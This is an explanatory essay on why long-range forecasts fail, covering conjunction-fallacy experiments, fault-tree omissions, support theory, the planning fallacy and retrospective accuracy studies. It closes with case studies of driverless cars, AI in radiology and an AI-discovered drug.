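Some psychologists think the experimenters were more at fault than the participants. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "credible" in ordinary language. People normally assume that what they are told is relevant, but Linda's description would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question. Participants therefore choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant, and with that meaning the longer statement is a reasonable answer.

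Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them judged the combined event more probable than one of its parts. Each student then had to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary participant who was not a native German speaker. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each statement. None of these students made the error, and 54 of their 55 explanations of "frequency" were mathematical.

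Tversky and Kahneman had argued that counting helps because people picture a definite group, in which one class visibly contains another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried to separate the effect of this picture from the effect of the question's wording. When they described a group of 200 women but asked for a "probability", 67 percent of students broke the conjunction rule. When they asked for a frequency without giving the size of the group, only 16 percent did. Each version had only about 25 participants, but the difference is large.

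The ambiguity of the word "probable" does not account for all the evidence. The question in the heart-attack survey was about percentages of men and did not use the word. Tversky and Kahneman also had 125 students bet on sequences of die rolls for a real $25, without mentioning probability, and 65 percent chose a sequence that could come up only if a shorter one on the list did too. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the die problem contains other ambiguities.

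An earlier dispute was about the word "and". In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups to answer the Linda problem in counts, and the estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" was still higher than for bank tellers. Hertwig objected that "and" can mean "or", as in "we invited friends and colleagues". His participants in Munich estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". With the less ambiguous "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the estimate was 125.

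Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to run joint experiments to settle the question, and a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, acted as arbiter and collected the data. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes three experiments in which separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig expected the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman expected it to persist.

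Hertwig and Kahneman were each right some of the time. The effect persisted when participants also had to judge unrelated categories, such as high school teachers. When they judged only one category, it disappeared with the wording "and are". Kahneman called this result a complete surprise. His explanation was that comparing categories encourages people to think in stereotypes, while a single item gets closer attention. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override the habit of judging by resemblance.

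*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) was a preregistered repeat of the test with 1,032 people recruited online. It used no unrelated categories, so Hertwig's phrase should have removed the effect, as it had in 2001, but the phrase made no difference.

| Average estimate out of 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
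|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, no unrelated categories | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, five unrelated categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, no unrelated categories | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The effect depends on the story. Chandrashekar and colleagues also used a sketch of James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family. Participants estimated that 18 of 100 people like James were Republicans and 15 were "Republicans and artists", so their estimates showed no conjunction error. Misreading probably accounts for part of the original Linda result, and counting helps people who see all the statements together. A forecaster who judges a single vivid scenario has neither counts nor other statements to compare.

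### How often officials were right

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps correctly still gives a bad forecast if those probabilities are wrong. Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four military education programmes between 2015 and 2023 to estimate the probability that single statements were true. The participants came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and made 63,130 judgements. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

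Friedman (2025) reports in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that statements the officials gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than 0.25. Their answers still reflected some knowledge, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often.

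The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman gave some participants a statement and others its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100 percent, but they added up to 110. This bias could matter in a list of prerequisites, where every question is whether a step will succeed. If a forecaster gave each of four steps a 90 percent chance, and each truly had a 57 percent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the forecast for all four would be 66 percent and the right answer 11 percent. Nobody has shown that the officials' error rate applies to the steps of a technology forecast.

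Brief training helped a little. At the start of some surveys, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all would have scored better if they had been less certain. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who had not read this. About nine-tenths of the gain came from greater caution. The trained group would still have done better by answering 50 percent every time. Because each official took only one survey, the experiment does not show whether the improvement lasted.

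These were quick answers to survey questions, and careful work may produce different errors. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, were only moderately overconfident, and events they rated 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time.

### Forecasts decades ahead

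None of these experiments asked about events decades away. The Istanbul forecasters looked at most 18 months ahead. Only 2,546 of Friedman's judgements were forecasts, and the examples Friedman gives could be scored within about a year. The officials were even more overconfident about the future than about current facts, though the forecasting questions may simply have been harder. Over 30 years, a technology has more time to meet each prerequisite, and people have more time to find alternative routes. People seem to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternatives will, so a longer horizon could make a forecast too high or too low.

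Researchers can check whether forecasts obey the conjunction rule without waiting for the outcome, but a forecaster can obey it and still be badly wrong. In the invented drone example, estimates of 80 percent for permission and 20 percent for all three conditions would be consistent even if the true chance of wide use were 2 percent. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to elicit errors, and they warn that the results do not measure how common such errors are elsewhere.

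A long-range forecaster can spend weeks on a question, write down the steps and multiply their probabilities with a calculator. This should prevent some of the arithmetical mistakes, but each probability still usually depends on judgement, and the multiplication does not correct for a step missing from the list. Participants in the experiments could not leave out a part of the combined event, because every part was printed on the page. Psychologists have studied omissions in other ways, such as with fault trees and unpacking.

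## Experiments on what people leave out of a forecast

A fault tree is a diagram in which engineers list the ways a system can fail. A car starts only if the battery has enough charge, fuel reaches the engine and the ignition works, so each branch of a tree headed "car fails to start" describes the failure of one prerequisite. Psychologists can remove a branch and measure how far people allow for the missing prerequisite.

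### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a tree with six named causes of a car failing to start and a seventh branch called "all other problems". They told the students that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility, then asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failed starts came from each branch.

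The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems". Another 29 saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief such as vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39 percent of failures. To allow fully for the missing causes, the second group would have had to put 46.8 percent under "all other problems". They put 14 percent there and spread most of the missing 39 percent over the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 percent.

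The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for both groups.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other problems" on the full tree | What it should have been after the removal | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
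| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for students with the same branches removed. The groups of mechanics were small, though, with 13 judging the full tree and 16 the shortened one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust completely.

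These figures show that the groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not necessarily that they were wrong about cars. The 46.8 percent comes from other students' estimates, which may also have been wrong. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start.

People judged a branch to be about as important when they saw only its name as when they saw all its sub-branches. But when a branch was split in two, they attributed about 30 percent more failures to the same problems. A forecaster who writes down "neighbours must consent" therefore probably gains little by adding detail beneath it, and splitting it into separate entries for noise complaints and zoning hearings may give it too much weight.

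The results also suggest that a single allowance for whatever is missing will usually be too small. In the earlier example of seven steps at 85 percent each, a forecaster who listed only four should have allowed a 39 percent chance of failure for the other three. The mechanics gave "all other problems" about half the probability it should have had. A forecaster who did the same would allow 19 percent and estimate the whole project's chance of success at 42 percent instead of the correct 32 percent. Nobody has measured the shortfall for technology forecasts, so the half is only an illustration.

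Engineers have made similar omissions outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, where the safety systems' cables ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Planners also overlook how people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage building on the flood plain, and average yearly losses have risen as a result. These cases are all known failures, so they don't show how often such omissions matter.

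### Support theory

Amos Tversky, who ran the conjunction experiments with Kahneman, later worked with the psychologist Derek Koehler on a general account of such results. *Support Theory* (1994) starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

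P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's main assumption is that unpacking a description (naming the parts of the event it covers) usually increases its support. Naming parts can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and draw their attention to ones they already knew about.

In one of the experiments, participants estimated a 58 percent chance that an American's death was due to natural causes. Others judged the causes separately, giving 18 percent to cancer, 22 percent to heart attack and 33 percent to other natural causes. These estimates add up to 73 percent, although they cover the same deaths.

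The formula also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities should add up to 100 percent, because both calculations use the same two amounts of support. The total should exceed 100 percent only when people judge three or more possibilities one at a time.

### Doctors and unnamed diagnoses

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested both predictions on doctors and medical students. In the first test, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The probabilities had to add up to 100 percent.

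The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 percent. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 percent, and they put gastroenteritis at 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the short-list group. Appendicitis is the textbook cause of pain in that location, so forgetting possible diagnoses probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

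In the second test, the researchers told 52 experienced doctors at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old farmer who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged the chance of one of four outcomes and knew that colleagues were judging the others, so forgetting the other outcomes could hardly have affected the answers.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
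| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so the total should have been 100 percent. All four averages were also higher than the rates in published studies.

One explanation is that people overrate whatever a researcher asks them about. To check this, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99, close to the 100 percent that support theory predicts when there are only two possibilities.

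Naming possibilities also changed what people chose to do. Another 148 students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 percent recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32 percent did, although her symptoms were the same.

### Experts on the future of countries

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, found the same excess in forecasts about world politics. In research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had foreign-policy experts work through scenarios for the future of countries, including Canada and Japan. After the experts considered in more and more detail how each future could come about, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent.

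The experts who drew on many different ideas were more prone to this than those who saw events through one big theory, though they were otherwise the better forecasters. They could see how almost any scenario might happen, and they raised the probability of each without lowering the others enough. Scenario exercises are a common remedy for narrow thinking, but here they made these experts' forecasts worse.

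### How long a task will take

When people forecast dates, they tend to leave out work. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when similar tasks have taken longer than planned. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported an experiment in which 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and they took 55.5 days. About 30 percent finished within the time they had predicted.

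Students were still overconfident when asked for probabilities. In a later study, they named dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure of finishing an academic project, but only 13, 19 and 45 percent of them, respectively, had finished by those dates.

The bias affects people's forecasts of their own work. Outside observers tend to overestimate how long a task will take. Bezos was forecasting his own company's project, so his position resembled the students'. But an academic project has few outside prerequisites, so the comparison applies to only part of the delay to Amazon's drones.

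In 2004 the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested whether people estimate the time a task will take more accurately if they first list its parts. The tasks included holiday shopping, getting ready for a date and formatting a document. Participants who listed the parts gave longer estimates, which reduced the planning fallacy, and the effect was larger for tasks with more parts.

### Whether success or failure gets the detail

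Unpacking can therefore move a forecast either way. Suppose a forecaster's support is 6 units for "delivery drones will be in wide use by a given year" and 4 units for "they won't be". The formula gives a probability of 60 percent. If somebody names several ways the project could fail, support for failure might rise to 6, and the probability falls to 50 percent. If somebody instead names several routes to success, support for success might rise to 8, and the probability rises to 67 percent. In either case, the forecaster has learned nothing new about drones unless they had overlooked one of the named possibilities.

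An experiment with 32 men who had experience planning searches for missing people used this kind of comparison. Those who began by considering five ways a missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who began with the possibilities inside it. Considering such detail could lead a real search team to look in the wrong place.

Someone who lists unlikely failures to reassure people may alarm them instead. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by explaining why each way the waste could escape is improbable. The audience might leave thinking that many things could go wrong.

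A list of prerequisites can make wide use of a technology seem more or less likely, depending on how the forecaster writes it. The forecaster might write that the regulator could refuse, costs could stay high and neighbours could object, which describes failure. A story in which the regulator agrees, costs fall and the neighbours drop their objections could make wide use seem more likely, much as adding an invasion of Poland made a break in relations seem more likely in the 1982 experiment. The companies that build a technology have reason to describe success in detail, and its critics have reason to describe failure, so readers who see only one account will probably be swayed by it.

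Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. This removes the most obvious imbalance, but the farmer's case shows it is not enough when people judge each possibility alone. Requiring probabilities to add up to 100 percent is not enough either, because the students with the shortened fault trees followed that rule and still gave too little probability to the missing branches.

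### When more detail has the opposite effect

Unpacking an event can make it seem less likely instead of more likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found this effect in six studies, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. A longer description is harder to take in, and people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. In other experiments, students gave a lower probability to death from natural causes when the description named causes that seemed unlikely. A critic who lists only far-fetched ways for a technology to fail may therefore make failure seem less likely.

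Researchers also disagree about why people underrate missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust the diagram to include everything important (credibility). Such trust would be reasonable if the tree came from an expert, and it would make a published forecast with an incomplete list more misleading than one with no list.

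Unpacking can make a forecast more or less accurate, depending on which way the forecast was wrong. It improved time estimates that were too short but worsened the scenario forecasts, in which experts already gave too much probability to too many futures. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, which compares conclusions assembled from parts with direct ones, warns that splitting a question rigidly can produce worse answers than judging it whole. Some evidence suggests that unpacking affects judgements about the distant future more than those about the near future, which would make long-range forecasts unusually sensitive to the wording of the question.

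## How past technology forecasts fared, from driverless cars to vaccines

Several researchers have counted how many old long-range forecasts came true, with results ranging from 14 to 76 percent. Much of the spread seems to arise because they counted different things as coming true.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had materialised down to "What were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as a hit if its average rating was at least "good".

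*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) counts about 45 of the 100 forecasts as hits. Those the panel rated highest included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Those it rated lowest included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far better result. They wrote that somebody responsible thought each innovation very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. He points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 83 percent, so they must have thought the items on the main list more likely still. Muehlhauser's reading is open to dispute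 because Kahn and Wiener denied that they were predicting anything in particular, but on any plausible version of it they were overconfident.

Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. He attributes this to computing hardware, which was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so. If he is right, that one trend met the cost prerequisite for many innovations, whereas mining the ocean floor needed a cheap process of its own.

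Some forecasts were technically feasible but failed for lack of demand, a prerequisite that engineers can easily overlook. The economist John Kay pointed out in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that automated grocery and department stores were already possible, "but we don't want them".

### Forecasts that had to hit a date

Albright's panel judged whether an innovation had arrived by about 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, set a harder test, requiring the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, according to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of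 Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*.

Fye and colleagues also found that experts were better at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. An expert may know that a technology is feasible but have little idea how long its slowest prerequisite will take.

The foundation Open Philanthropy then funded a larger study of forecasts at least ten years long. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435. The forecasts covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Under the same 30 percent rule, 152 of the 435 (35 percent) were hits. For technology alone the figure was 37 percent, far above the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues had found for long forecasts. Open Philanthropy had picked the documents partly for their analytical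 rigour, which may account for some of the gap.

Accuracy did not fall with forecast length in this study. The hit rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. However, the 30 percent rule is easier to meet for longer forecasts, because a 30-year forecast has an 18-year window in which to come true and a ten-year forecast has only six years.

Mullins put the hit rate of a random guess at 21 percent and concluded that all seven forecasting methods did better, but two had lower hit rates. Forecasts based on expert opinion were right 17 percent of the time in the main analysis, and a small group based on reviews of sources was right 13 percent of the time. The statistical test could show only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being any better.

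The study also concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That holds only for events that happened, because a researcher cannot measure the dating error of an event that never came. Adding up the study's tables gives this breakdown of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis:

| Outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Event happened within the window | 152 | 36% |
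| Event happened, but outside the window | 84 | 20% |
| No date for the event, presumably because it had not happened | 187 | 44% |

A forecast that leaves out a prerequisite that is never met ends up in the last row. When events forecast by experts did happen, they arrived about six years earlier than predicted on average, although there were only 19 of them. So the same experts predicted many things that did not happen and gave dates that were too late for many that did.

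### What counts as a hit

Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported by far the best results. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel, and had ten senior Army technologists grade them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. This difference fits Albright's finding about computers.

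Their definition of success was also by far the easiest to meet. They counted a forecast as entirely true if someone, anywhere in the developed world, had built a working system and had qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even as an experiment. They deliberately ignored whether any army had adopted the technology widely, because that depends on wars and budgets. This is reasonable for planning research, but it leaves out most of the prerequisites for getting from a working system to wide use.

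| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Average panel rating of "good" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length, either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten years or longer, in six fields | The same rule | 35% |
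| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in use, even experimentally | Average grade of 0.76 |

These results don't show how often a hidden prerequisite caused a forecast to fail, because the researchers did not record the reasons for failure. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast, such as its method, subject and length, but found no combination that predicted accuracy. Albright's panel could label an unfulfilled forecast "not yet" or "just wrong", but neither label identifies what was missing. Kott and Perconti removed the conditions that forecasters had stated. For example, if a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some line of research, they scored the unconditional claim that it would be available by then.

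Vague wording is another problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another forecast in the same document was that a lightweight, rocket-type infantry weapon would be available by 1984. The bazooka had entered service by 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

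### Political forecasts over 25 years

Philip Tetlock's research on experts avoided much of this vagueness by asking for probabilities of precisely defined events. In 1988 and 1997 he also asked some questions with horizons of up to 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change.

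The researchers scored the answers as Friedman did, where 0 is perfect. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When the specialists thought a country more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Expertise gave no advantage on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092.

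The forecasters also misjudged how risk builds up over time. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. Most forecasts that started at 10 percent or more rose by less than this formula implies. The researchers think it more likely that people anchored on their first estimate than that the risk was lower in later years. If technology forecasters do the same, they will give too little weight to the extra time a long horizon allows for meeting each prerequisite.

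The samples were small, and the forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, so new technologies may be harder to forecast.

### Famous failures are a selected sample

The large studies leave out the reasons, so anyone who wants them has to look at individual cases, and the famous ones are not typical. Muehlhauser observes that people cite a few prescient forecasts to argue that long-range forecasting works, or a few embarrassing ones to argue that it is hopeless. A wrong forecast by a well-known person also makes a better story than a correct one by somebody obscure, and nobody writes about technologies that no one forecast. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without a forecast, and they call this perhaps the most serious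 limitation of their work.

Forecasts are too pessimistic often enough to matter. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that forecasts are far too optimistic, but lists mobile phones and computers as exceptions because their success surprised even some of the people who built them. Most forecasts of AI capability since 2025 have also underestimated the pace of progress.

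The roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a less selective record, because he has scored his own dated forecasts every January since 2019 (Brooks, 2019, *Predictions Scorecard*). When he made them on January 1, 2018, many people thought he was very pessimistic about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that he was a little too optimistic overall. Yet he made no forecast about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and did not foresee its growth from 46 total launches to 582.

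The four cases below show which conditions the forecasters stated and which they left out. These cases are famous too, so they can't show how often each kind of error occurs.

### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a high-volume car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. BMW also set 2021 as its date for a fully automated car. That autumn, John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

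Ford attached conditions to its forecast, all of them about the car itself. It promised a car that could drive itself only within limits, such as a mapped area, and it invested in companies that made laser sensors, maps and vision software.

In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the forecast "driverless taxis will exist by 2021" would have counted as correct. But Ford and Lyft had promised large numbers of driverless cars, and neither came close. Ford closed Argo AI, its self-driving partner, in October 2022, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

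The meaning of "self driving car" has also changed. Brooks recalls that it originally meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere. People now use it for taxi services, which can stay within the streets the company has mapped.

A driverless car service must also handle rare situations, and a working car has turned out not to be enough for that. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person at the company. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff answered them. Stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. The company had enough staff for scattered requests, but not for thousands at once from a single cause. Brooks asks what would happen in an earthquake,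 when the mobile network might fail as well.

Those helpers add a cost that the 2016 announcements left out. Waymo pays casual workers around $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open, and other workers clean the cars and plug them in. A human taxi driver does all this as part of the job. Brooks thinks that how often people have to intervene will determine whether the business is profitable.

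Permission can also be withdrawn. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and California suspended its permits. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) links the authorities' action to traffic jams, interference with emergency crews and injuries to bystanders. General Motors closed Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. A company has to win permission in each new place and then keep it, so a forecaster who treats permission as a one-time step will overestimate the chance of wide use.

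In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber provides tens of millions of trips a day worldwide. Driverless taxis are now a real business in some cities, but Zimmer had expected them to carry most of Lyft's passengers by 2021.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and, like Bezos with his drones, hedged only on the date, allowing that it might take ten.

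Hinton forecast that software would read scans better than people, and he advised training no more radiologists. The advice follows from the forecast only if better software reduces the need for radiologists, which depends on several conditions he did not mention.

The largest hidden prerequisite is that reading scans must be most of a radiologist's job. Dhanoa and colleagues found in 2013 that radiologists in Vancouver spent only about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as consulting other doctors, supervising examinations and performing procedures. By Amdahl's formula, instant reading would let the same radiologists handle at most about 1.6 times as many cases. Cheaper scans might also lead doctors to order more of them.

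Other conditions are legal and financial. Somebody must be liable when a reader misses a tumour, and a hospital that drops the radiologist may have to accept that liability itself. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays a fee for a doctor's interpretation of a scan. A 1992 American law requires a qualified doctor to interpret mammograms, so software could not replace the doctor in that task however accurate it became.

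A Swedish trial shows that AI can help read mammograms without replacing radiologists. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI support found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

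This is strong evidence that the software is useful, and Hinton was broadly right about the direction. But a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it can't show how the software would have done alone. For a radiologist who spends a third of the week reading, a 44 percent cut in reading saves only about 15 percent of the week.

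Hinton's ten years have now passed, and hospitals are still hiring and training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. That May, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Hospitals that followed his advice would have been short of staff by the early 2020s, because a radiologist needs years of training after medical school.

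### Drugs found with AI

Drug development is unusual because the main prerequisites are known in advance and there are data on how often drugs meet them. A drug must pass three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it in a large group of patients. The industry association BIO and its partners calculated how often drugs moved from each stage to the next between 2011 and 2020.

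| Stage | Drugs that pass it | Chance of approval for a drug entering it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The 7.9 percent is the product of all four pass rates, which the chain rule allows because each rate covers only the drugs that reached that stage. The rates also account for some hidden prerequisites, because a drug counts as a failure even if the company dropped it after running out of money or being beaten by a rival. Wong, Siah and Lo traced individual development programmes instead, and in 2019 they put the overall chance higher, at 13.8 percent.

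The best-known drug found with AI is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. On September 9, 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in what it describes as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would be late 2029 or 2030.

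"If things go well" covers two steps with known odds. A typical drug at this stage has a 52 percent chance of approval, so the chance of approval by 2030 should be no more than about even, before accounting for delays or the drug itself. The earlier evidence for rentosertib is encouraging but limited. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Among other drugs for the same disease, ziritaxestat, zinpentraxin alfa and pamrevlumab all failed in Phase 3 between 2021 and 2023, while nerandomilast succeeded and won American approval in October 2025.

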